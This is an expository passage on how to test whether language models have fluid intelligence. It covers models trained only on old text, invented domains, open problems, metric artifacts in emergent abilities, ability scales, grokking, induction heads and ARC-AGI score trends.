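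Other developers chose their cutoffs with physics in mind. According to its model card, *GPT-1905* was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text that covers Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon. The developer of a sister model with an earlier cutoff, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, trained it further on nineteenth-century physics texts to prepare it for reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. If the rewards in that last stage come from a judge who knows later physics, they can reveal part of the answer even though every training document is old.

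Later knowledge gets into old text in many ways. Libraries add stamps and catalogue entries, editors add introductions and footnotes, and some documents carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues found that modern transcription software can insert modern facts into its transcripts of old pages. The developer of GPT-1900 had to build a separate version because the standard one included some data from after 1900.

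Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishing details. They also took precautions when they taught TypewriterLM to follow instructions, which developers usually do with examples from people or modern models. Nearly every word in an example answer had to come from a document written before 1913. To look for leaks, they measured how much 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 surprised each model:

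surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the description) / length in bytes.

A model that gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ has a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte. For models trained on old text, surprise was higher for events after their cutoff than for earlier events. It changed much less over time for Meta's modern Llama-3.1-8B.

This check measures average surprise, so it can miss leaks that matter. talkie's average surprise was also higher for events after 1930, yet it could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list laws from his New Deal, and give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. A few leaked pages would hardly change the average over thousands of events, but a single footnote on relativity could ruin a test of whether a model can discover the theory.

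Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues repeat the question but did not test talkie on it. They ran a more modest test of whether models with no knowledge of digital computers can learn to program from a few examples in the prompt. They counted an exercise as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. The models improved slowly with size, but they solved only exercises that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example.

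In the best case, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, so that "hello" becomes "mjqqt". Asked to write the decoder, the model copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but copying the example and changing it slightly at random would sometimes produce this answer too, especially in 100 attempts.

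### Whether such small models can test the claim

Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice questions on school science from ARC, a test unrelated to ARC-AGI. Most questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43% | 28% |
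| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 51% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

Some of these questions must be unfair to a model from 1900, because they use modern vocabulary or facts. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a "modern twin" that had the same design and training computation but learned from web text. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the performance gap. Poor transcription of the old text probably explains some of the rest. In their experiments, models trained on machine-read old text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same computation on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

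A model that barely beats guessing on school science will not discover relativity. Everyone in the dispute would predict its failure, so failing wouldn't be evidence against any of them. A success would be so surprising that the most likely explanation would be a leak of later text into the training data. These models therefore can't test Ruthenis's claim at their present size. It would make more sense to begin with discoveries from before the cutoff. If talkie can't follow a derivation in electromagnetism that its training data explain, there is no point in asking it for a new one.

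Larger models may do better. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the team planned a GPT-3-level version for summer 2026 and thought it could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to match GPT-3.5. A model at that level would still be far less capable than the models that now solve research problems, which also get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. Developers could probably add some reinforcement learning without leaking much post-1930 knowledge by using computer-generated arithmetic and logic problems.

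Models with different training cutoffs could also help researchers choose the interval between cutoff and discovery. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes small models whose training data end in successive recent years. With a more capable series, researchers could take one discovery and find the earliest cutoff at which a model can still make it. If success declined gradually as the interval grew, Ruthenis's two extremes would be ends of a scale, and researchers would not have to find the one right interval in advance.

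For current models, the nearest substitute is to compare performance on research papers from before and after each model's stated cutoff, as *InquiTree* (2026) does with 30 papers. It finds that AI agents struggle with the later ones. This is consistent with the agents relying on what they have read, but some of the cutoffs are estimates, and newer papers may also be harder. The time between the cutoffs and the later papers is also short, so even a good score would fall on the easy side of Ruthenis's dilemma.

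### Subjects that nobody has studied

Instead of withholding knowledge of a subject, a tester can invent one and teach it in the prompt. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought Ruthenis's test was too hard, because the vast majority of people would do no better. The participant proposed inventing games, or new mathematical structures about which a model would have to prove theorems. Another suggestion was to have the model prove that an unfamiliar problem is at least as hard as a known one. Mathematicians have a general technique for such proofs, but most of the work is finding the right construction for the particular problem.

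An invented structure can be less new than it looks. Suppose a tester defines

*a* ∘ *b* = *a* + *b* + *ab*

and asks whether (*a* ∘ *b*) ∘ *c* always equals *a* ∘ (*b* ∘ *c*). A solver can expand both sides, or notice that 1 + (*a* ∘ *b*) = (1 + *a*)(1 + *b*). The new operation is then ordinary multiplication with every number shifted by one, and the answer is yes. Someone who sees this unaided has had a small insight. But the operation is also a standard exercise in algebra textbooks, so a model may simply recognise it.

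Random generation makes this less likely. In 2024 a LessWrong author proposed an experiment in which a program creates a small domain with its own rules and vocabulary. A model would have to form hypotheses about the domain, design experiments to test them and reach conclusions that match the rules. For example, the program might generate a rule that a "zorp" glows only when it touches two "frims" of different sizes. The model could place objects and see which ones glowed. The tester would know the right answer, and no document on the internet would contain it.

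A critic of language models thought this was a good start but would not prove intelligence. The critic expected models to solve the very easy questions and do badly on difficult ones, and suggested using the same odd wording for familiar material to measure how much of the difficulty came from the wording. The critic also suggested training a model on nothing but numbers and addition. The tester would then explain multiplication in terms of addition, and division in terms of multiplication, to see how many such layers of explanation the model could follow. This test resembles Ruthenis's chain of small steps, but uses arithmetic that children can follow.

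Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, applies the idea to physics. A model has to reason within an unfamiliar set of physical laws in four stages: induction, formulation, prediction and review. Scoring each stage separately is better than marking only the final answer, because it can distinguish a model that never found the law from one that found it but applied it wrongly. Zhang also fixed the test plans in advance.

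These tests fit the psychologists' idea of fluid intelligence well, but they would probably not persuade Ruthenis. He already accepts that a model can treat "vulpnftj" as a variable, and he could say that a zorp also fills a slot the model already has. If the tester explains the new concepts in the prompt, the model only has to use them, not invent them. Developers could also generate invented subjects for models to practice on, as they can with grid puzzles.

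### Unsolved problems

Unsolved problems are a dated-knowledge test in which T1 is today. The answer can't be in the training data unless someone published it and specialists overlooked it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes success on these problems as the strongest evidence of scientific ability. It says researchers should fix the question, the system, the information available and any human help before they know the result, and then have the result checked independently.

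Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, about 3%, in a run with a fixed budget. Because the list and budget were fixed, this result is more informative than a company's report of its best successes. But the percentage is not comparable with an ordinary test score, because mathematicians had solved none of these problems when Epoch chose them. The 66 failures are little evidence about fluid intelligence, since nearly everyone who has it would fail on all 68.

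OpenAI released far more results on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which presented 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when a Lean proof is correct, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new. Calculating the model's success rate would also require knowing how many problems it attempted.

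*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect failed attempts alongside discoveries. It starts from an earlier theory of why language models state falsehoods. Under that theory's assumptions, no learning algorithm can make discoveries, because almost no probability is left for true statements that aren't in the data. The paper instead assumes a small frontier of conjectures that the data make more plausible than noise but don't settle. A model that guesses from this frontier produces both discoveries and errors, and the paper derives a limit on the ratio between them. A proof checker can then pick out the discoveries, so a system that guesses widely and checks reliably could find many new theorems.

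### New abstractions or wide recombination

Solving a problem doesn't show whether the model formed a new concept or combined old ones across a wider range than any mathematician could. The same doubt applies to the problem that Claude Opus 4.6 solved for Knuth. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that recombination can be creative, and that many human discoveries joined existing facts in a way that no one had recognised. The difference may not matter under the substitution view, but it matters under the threshold view, because Ruthenis expects models without general intelligence to recombine ideas but not to build long chains of new ones.

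Mathematicians could get some evidence from the proof itself by finding a definition that the model introduced and that later steps depend on, then rewriting the proof without it. If the proof grows from ten pages to twelve, the definition was a convenience, but if it grows to a thousand, the definition made the proof far simpler. It would be stronger evidence if the model went on to use the concept in other problems, since Ruthenis's test requires a model to reuse what it has built. OpenAI's manuscripts could provide such evidence if some of them rely on ideas first introduced in others.

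The record of the search would also help. A model that tested a million combinations of known lemmas probably needed less fluid intelligence than one that tried three approaches and changed its definitions after each failure. Companies would have to publish the failed attempts along with the proof.

The most direct check would be to withhold knowledge again. Suppose a model writes a proof that combines a technique from geometry with one from number theory. Researchers could train a similar model without the geometric technique and give it the same problem. If the first model had only combined two techniques it had read about, the second should usually fail. If the second model worked out the missing technique, as Ruthenis expected his biologist to do with the physics, a broad memory could not explain its success.

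## How scoring and training can each produce sudden gains

Even a test that measured only fluid intelligence would not settle whether it grows gradually or suddenly. Steady progress can look like a sudden gain if the scoring is strict or if all the questions are about equally hard. Other sudden gains reflect a real change in how a network solves problems, and researchers have studied several of these closely in small models.

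### Emergent abilities and the 2023 reply

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of cases in which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance, but models with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Asking a model to reason step by step helped only once models reached about 100 billion parameters.

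Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

One of their examples also shows that a flat line does not prove a model lacks some essential ingredient. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

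Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. If an answer takes ten steps and a model gets each step right independently with probability *p*, the chance that the whole answer is right is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
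|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Counting wrong steps shows improvement as soon as a model's accuracy on each step starts to rise. But when only fully correct answers earn credit, the score barely changes as per-step accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, then climbs by about 80 points as accuracy rises from 80% to 99%.

A short test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets 0.6% of answers right has a better than even chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so its developers may report that it can't do the task at all.

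Schaeffer and colleagues connected this to model size. The average error in predicting the next token, known as the loss, falls smoothly as models grow. If it follows a power law, the accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is roughly

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*, where *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*).

*N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and *α* are constants, with *α* below zero so that *p* rises with size. The formula is smooth, but for long answers the curve stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false.

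"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains come from the scoring method, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on GPT-3 models of different sizes. When the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. Under the original strict scoring, even the smallest models scored above chance once there were many more test questions. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the expected answer, and the other gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the right option as the most likely.

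Multiple-choice scoring can hide progress even when the answer is a single letter. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 35% gets no credit, while a slightly better model that gives them 34% and 32% gets full credit. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in networks that reconstruct images, where nobody had reported any, by applying a strict enough standard.

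ARC-AGI's all-or-nothing scoring can have the same effect. If a model gets each cell of a ten-by-ten grid right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 37% of the grids. At 99.9%, it completes 90%. This matters most when the model applies the right rule but makes occasional errors. A model that applies the wrong rule will get many cells wrong at once, so its errors are not independent and a small gain in accuracy per cell won't be enough to solve the grid.

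### What the criticism leaves unexplained

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Wei's reply that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. A bank has no use for a total with nine out of ten digits correct. Many dangerous abilities are similar, since a ten-step cyberattack that fails at the seventh step may do no harm. Strict scoring is therefore often a better guide than partial credit to what people can do with a model, though partial credit better shows how the model is changing.

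The smooth curve can warn of a sudden gain only if someone knows which strict score will rise and when. Another researcher told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict this. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss improved smoothly on six BIG-Bench tasks while small models still scored near chance, but the loss did not show at what model size the scores would rise.

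A better challenge came from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which compared models by their loss instead of their size. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, such as trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. At that loss, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 11% (e^−2.2).

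Du and colleagues summarize this as

performance = *f*(loss) if loss < *η*, and 0 otherwise,

where *η* is the threshold, 0 means guessing, and *f* increases as the loss falls. They checked two of the four sets, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score improved a little before it, but only to 0.75, which a model can reach by giving all four options 25%:

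(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

This is good evidence that strict scoring doesn't explain every threshold. But the scores start to rise at 2.2 and then climb gradually, so the finding is closer to a delayed start than a sudden jump. The agreement between the four sets is also less striking because two are exam collections and the other two are the same school mathematics problems in different languages. MMLU and C-Eval draw heavily on knowledge, so the threshold may have nothing to do with fluid intelligence.

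*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) summarizes the view of some researchers that emergent abilities come from in-context learning. On this view, larger models have become better at picking up a task from the prompt, rather than gaining many separate abilities. The jumps would then be more relevant to fluid intelligence, which is much closer to picking up a task from examples than to knowing the answers.

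The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside networks during a single training run. It describes identifying which jumps in behaviour come from a change in mechanism as an unsolved problem. Another review, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), recommends checking whether a jump still appears when the metric, subset of questions or prompt changes, and whether a mechanism explains it.

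### How equally hard questions make a steep curve

A jump can also come from the choice of questions. Psychologists study this with item response theory, which estimates a latent ability from answers to individual test items. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* (theta) is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how quickly that chance rises as *θ* passes *b*.

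Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year from 2 to 8. It takes a narrow test, on which every item has a difficulty of 5, and a wide test, with equal numbers of items at each whole-number difficulty from 2 to 8. Every item on both tests has a discrimination of 2.

| Ability | Narrow test | Wide test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 3 | 2% | 22% |
| 4 | 12% | 36% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 88% | 64% |
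| 7 | 98% | 78% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 91% |

The model's ability grows at the same rate on both tests, but its scores don't. On the wide test it gains about 14 points a year. On the narrow test it scores almost nothing for two years, gains 76 points as its ability rises from 4 to 6, and then seems to stop improving.

Real tests can easily end up with a narrow range of difficulty. Designers have little reason to include problems that every model already solves, and they leave out problems that nobody can solve. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when existing tests can't separate similar models, there is pressure to make one that can, and the new test may have too many tasks near the level of current models. The ARC-AGI tests focus on problems that people can solve and current models can't, which is likely to bunch the difficulties in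 the same way. Scores on such a test could therefore rise steeply even if fluid intelligence grew steadily. A wide range of difficulties would make the test more informative, as would publishing the results for each task.

Learning one skill can also let a model solve many test items at once. The post gives the example of FrontierMath, a collection of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points could mean that a model has become much better at mathematics, or that it has learned one trick that solves 60 similar problems. Researchers can tell these apart only by looking at which problems the model solved.

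### Ability has no natural unit

Researchers could try to avoid these distortions by plotting *θ* instead of the raw score, but *θ* has no built-in unit. The formula gives the same probabilities if someone doubles every ability and difficulty and halves every discrimination, or if they add 10 to every ability and difficulty. These changes are harmless, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because a straight line stays straight.

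Other changes bend the line. Let *φ* = e^*θ* and *β* = e^*b*. The formula then becomes

*P* = *φ*^*a* / (*φ*^*a* + *β*^*a*),

which predicts exactly the same answers. If *θ* is 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive years, *φ* is about 7, 20, 55 and 148. One researcher could publish a chart of steady progress and another a chart of exponential growth, and no set of test results could show which of them had the right scale.

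Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that this problem undermines most claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. A test can show that one AI model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the statistical model used to measure it. Lewis notes that Epoch's researchers, who combine many tests into one index, tried replacing their S-shaped logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The curve and the line fitted the data almost equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation. Under Epoch's method, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 might also be double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many people had the opposite impression. Lewis sees no reason to expect the index to match such impressions, because the sizes of the gaps between its scores come mostly from the assumptions behind it.

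In the special case where every item has a discrimination of 1, the formula does give ability a unit. One extra unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every item, easy or hard. But this unit measures success at answering test questions, and doubling someone's odds on a mathematics test doesn't make them twice as good at mathematics. Items also usually differ in discrimination, so an extra unit of ability raises the odds more on some items than on others.

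Lewis also mentions the psychologist Joel Michell's odd result that a scale loses its intervals when the measurement becomes perfect. If every item separates test-takers perfectly, so that everyone above its difficulty passes and everyone below it fails, the results show only the order of the test-takers. Someone who passes ten items is better than someone who passes nine, but the results don't show by how much. This suggests that the intervals were never really a property of the ability. Lewis's possible answer is that items with a gradual curve may carry more information.

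So saying whether progress is linear or accelerating requires a reference point outside the test. The earlier forum post favours measures that already have a unit, such as the length of tasks a model can complete (in human working time), how much faster people work with AI, or how much money an AI agent earns. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of task length.

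Lewis doubts that measuring tasks by human time solves the problem. The time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so exponential growth in task length could correspond to steady growth in ability. Treating task length as ability is also odd, because if it doubles every six months, the gain over the last seven months is always larger than everything achieved before them, including the invention of computers. He considers economic measures the least bad, mainly because people care about money and jobs for their own sake. But tying a measure to something people care about doesn't make it safe to extend its trend. One commenter who liked revenue as a measure noted that extending its trend implied Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

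Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a curve, which weakens both sides' use of trend lines. But it can't create or remove a true break, or make unrelated tests turn upward at the same moment. A break in training, or many abilities changing together, is therefore better evidence about whether growth is gradual or sudden than the overall shape of a curve.

### Grokking and the progress beneath it

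Ruthenis compared the arrival of general intelligence to grokking, and the evidence for grokking doesn't depend on one strict score. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers of about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn how numbers behave only from the equations it saw.

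In their best-known example, the operation was division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that wraps around at 97 as a clock does at 12. The network trained on half of the equations in the table. It memorised these almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, but solved hardly any of the others until about 100,000 steps. By about a million steps, it solved nearly all of them. It had moved from recalling answers to using the pattern behind them, and its accuracy on the training equations did not indicate that this change was coming.

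The delay depended on the amount of training data. For one operation, when the training set was 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point of data removed increased the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, the network tended to learn the rule at about the same time as the examples. Some operations were so irregular that the network never found a rule.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what was happening inside a one-layer transformer as it learned to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it suddenly became able to add the rest.

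The finished network treats numbers as rotations around a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it turns by an angle proportional to *a*, then by one proportional to *b*, and compares the result with every possible answer *c*. For each candidate, it adds up terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When *c* is the right answer, every cosine is 1. If the five count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and an answer that is off by one gets about −2. Using several frequencies makes the right answer stand out, since a single slow rotation would barely distinguish it from its neighbours.

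Nanda and colleagues could then track the method as it formed. They measured how well the network did when it could use only the five key frequencies, and how badly it did on its training examples without them. Both measures changed steadily before the network's accuracy on new pairs rose. The network first memorised its training examples, then gradually developed the rotation method. In a final cleanup phase, weight decay, a training setting that constantly shrinks the weights, removed what remained of the memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly during this cleanup, after the network had learned the general method.

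This finding partly supports Ruthenis's view, since a new way of solving problems had formed before it was visible in the results. But he expects the mechanism itself to change abruptly, and here it grew gradually. The finding also offers only limited reassurance to people who hope for a warning. Nanda and colleagues could define their measures because they had already worked out the finished algorithm, and nobody knows what algorithm to look for in general intelligence.

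Grokking also depends on the details of training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used a theory about the overall size of a network's weights to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other simple statistical methods. They suggest it may occur wherever a search for solutions has to balance error against complexity. Since even linear regression can show a late jump in accuracy, such a jump is a sign that a learner switched from one way of fitting its data to another, not that it is intelligent.

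### Induction heads

Researchers have found another change of mechanism that is more directly relevant to language models. A transformer uses components called attention heads to draw on earlier text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already appeared in the prompt. If a story mentions "Mrs Quindle" once and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Quindle" next.

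*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains that this takes two heads in different layers. One records, for each token, which token came before it. The other uses those records to find the token that followed an earlier "Mrs" and copies it. Neither head could do much with a new name alone, but together they can handle names that never occurred in training because they copy from the prompt.

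Induction heads appear at about the same point in training as the ability to learn from the prompt. That could be a coincidence, so researchers have tested the link by removing the heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) did this in three models that had to learn patterns in invented sequences. Without induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. In-context learning on this task therefore depended on induction heads, though the largest model seems to have had another mechanism as well.

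More recent work shows that the heads can form suddenly but at a predictable time, at least in a simplified setting. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a modified transformer on a minimal task can change its weights in only 19 independent directions. In their experiments, three of these accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the prompt length, so doubling the length made it take about four times as long.

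An induction head provides a very modest form of fluid intelligence, since extending a pattern from earlier in the input is only a small part of what a matrix puzzle requires. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that these heads do more than literal copying and play a major part in in-context learning generally, even in large models. The removal experiment is consistent with that, but it used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

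### From recalling tasks to solving new ones

The experiment closest to the question of fluid intelligence varied how many different tasks a model trained on. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues gave a transformer sequences of inputs and outputs and trained it to predict the next output. Each task was a different hidden linear rule connecting the inputs to the outputs. Every version of the model trained on the same number of sequences, about 128 million, and only the number of different rules changed.

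A model can predict the next output in a sequence by recalling a rule from training or by working out the rule from the examples it is shown. As a simplified case, suppose that during training the output was always either twice or five times the input. In a new sequence, an input of 2 gives an output of 6, and the model has to predict the output for 4. A model that relies on recall uses the most similar rule it knows, "twice the input", and answers about 8, while a model that works out the new rule, "three times the input", answers 12.

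With up to about 64 training rules, the model behaved almost exactly like an ideal learner that assumes every sequence must come from one of those rules. It did very well on familiar rules but could not solve new ones. With many more training rules, it solved new ones too. For a small version of the model, the threshold was about 2,900 rules (2^11.5). Above it, the model learned much like one that saw an unlimited variety of rules. Training four times as long changed these results little.

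Recall is the best strategy for a model that only encounters the rules it was trained on. The models that could solve new rules had moved away from recall, even though their training did not reward solving new rules.

This resembles a change from crystallized to fluid intelligence in the same kind of model. It supports the idea, discussed earlier as a possible answer to the substitution view, that practice on enough different problems can turn stored solutions into a general method. It may also explain why the two sides of the debate reach different conclusions about language models. A model may have passed the threshold for types of problem that are common and varied in its training data but still rely on recall for rare types.

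The new rules were linear, like all the old ones, so the model had learned to solve only one family of problems. In Ruthenis's terms, it had built a good module with a slot for the rule. His view requires a single threshold beyond which a system can handle any family, and an experiment with one family can't show whether such a threshold exists.

### Whether a large model would show the change

A large model learns many skills, and sudden changes in each can add up to a smooth average. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) makes this point about the loss. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, each all at once at a random point in training, and developers test it at 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. About ten skills will arrive between one checkpoint and the next, usually between 4 and 16, so the average score will rise fairly steadily, by about 1 percentage point each time.

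If 200 of the 1,000 skills instead depended on the same new component, the average would rise by 20 points when that component appeared. A smooth average is therefore evidence against a sudden change that many abilities depend on, but not against sudden changes in separate skills. It is also only weak evidence against Ruthenis's core, which would contribute very little at first.

Modular addition is a separate skill, and grokking it would not noticeably change a large model's overall score. Induction heads are a better candidate for a shared mechanism, because many tasks involve learning from the prompt. If each type of problem has its own task-diversity threshold, a large model would pass thousands of them at different times, and its fluid intelligence would appear to grow gradually. But if passing some thresholds made the rest easier to pass, the gains could come close together.

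*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, while very small models were trained, and found that they changed abruptly at the same time. The paper takes this as a sign of a real reorganisation. Continuous measures avoid the problem of strict scoring, but word length and vocabulary both describe the words a model uses, so one would expect them to shift together. Simultaneous changes in measures as different as arithmetic, chess and grid puzzles would be stronger evidence.

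The developers of large models could look for this by testing one model on many unrelated tasks throughout training. Du and colleagues saved a version of each of their three largest models about every 43 billion tokens, or some 70 times in a run of 3 trillion. Even on that schedule, a transition that took 10 billion tokens would look like a jump. Outside researchers usually have only the finished models, released months apart. The data, size and training methods may all have changed between releases, so it is much harder for them to tell whether a model has a new mechanism or stronger versions of the old ones.

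## Growth across model releases from 2019 to 2026

Outside researchers can study only finished models, but they now have several years of releases to compare. ARC Prize has scored language models on its puzzles and games, Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. All of these series rise faster after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Whether they also show a sudden jump depends a good deal on the series and the scale used.

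### Scores on the grid puzzles

ARC Prize calls a score verified when it has certified the result on its hidden tasks. An independent academic panel audits the process, according to ARC Prize, although five leading AI companies also sponsor its work on ARC-AGI-3. These are some of the main verified scores on the first two versions, with the cost per task where it matters for the argument:

| Test | Date | Model | Score | Cost per task |
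|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| | May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| | June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | |
| | September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | |
| | December 2024 | o1 | about 30% | |
| | December 2024 | o3 preview, less compute | 75.7% | |
| | December 2024 | o3 preview, more compute | 87.5% | about $4,500 (estimate) |
| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
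| | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3 | 3% | |
| | July 2025 | Grok 4 | 16% | |
| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% | $15.72 |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% | $13.62 |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | $0.96 |

The top model score on ARC-AGI-1 matches human scores. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the two people who tried the original hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%. By March 2026, The Decoder considered both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 effectively saturated, largely because of the software developers had built around the models.

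The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, hardly moved the ARC-AGI-1 record, scoring only 4 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model. A preview of o3 scored much higher three months later, but OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles and never released it. The o3 that customers got in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting, so scores rise less steeply on a chart of released models than on a chart of everything ARC Prize tested.

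### ARC-AGI-3 on two scales

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 has taken months instead of years. The scores below all come from ARC Prize's own harness (the Standard one, in Astra's case) and its hidden games. The table also gives them as log-odds,

log-odds = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the score as a fraction. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts for much more than going from 50% to 51%, because it doubles the odds.

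| Date | Model | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | | −5.3 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.3 | −2.5 | 2.8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | +0.5 | 1.4 |

Each step is larger than the one before in percentage points, which looks like acceleration, but in log-odds the first step is the largest and the gains then shrink. Neither scale is the correct one because, as Lewis argued, ability has no natural unit.

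The largest step in log-odds is the least reliable, because ARC Prize changed its standard instructions between the two scores being compared. Better memory alone can raise a score as much as a new model does. When OpenAI changed two settings for Sol on the public games, Sol's score rose by 1.4 in log-odds, as much as the step from Opus 5 to Astra.

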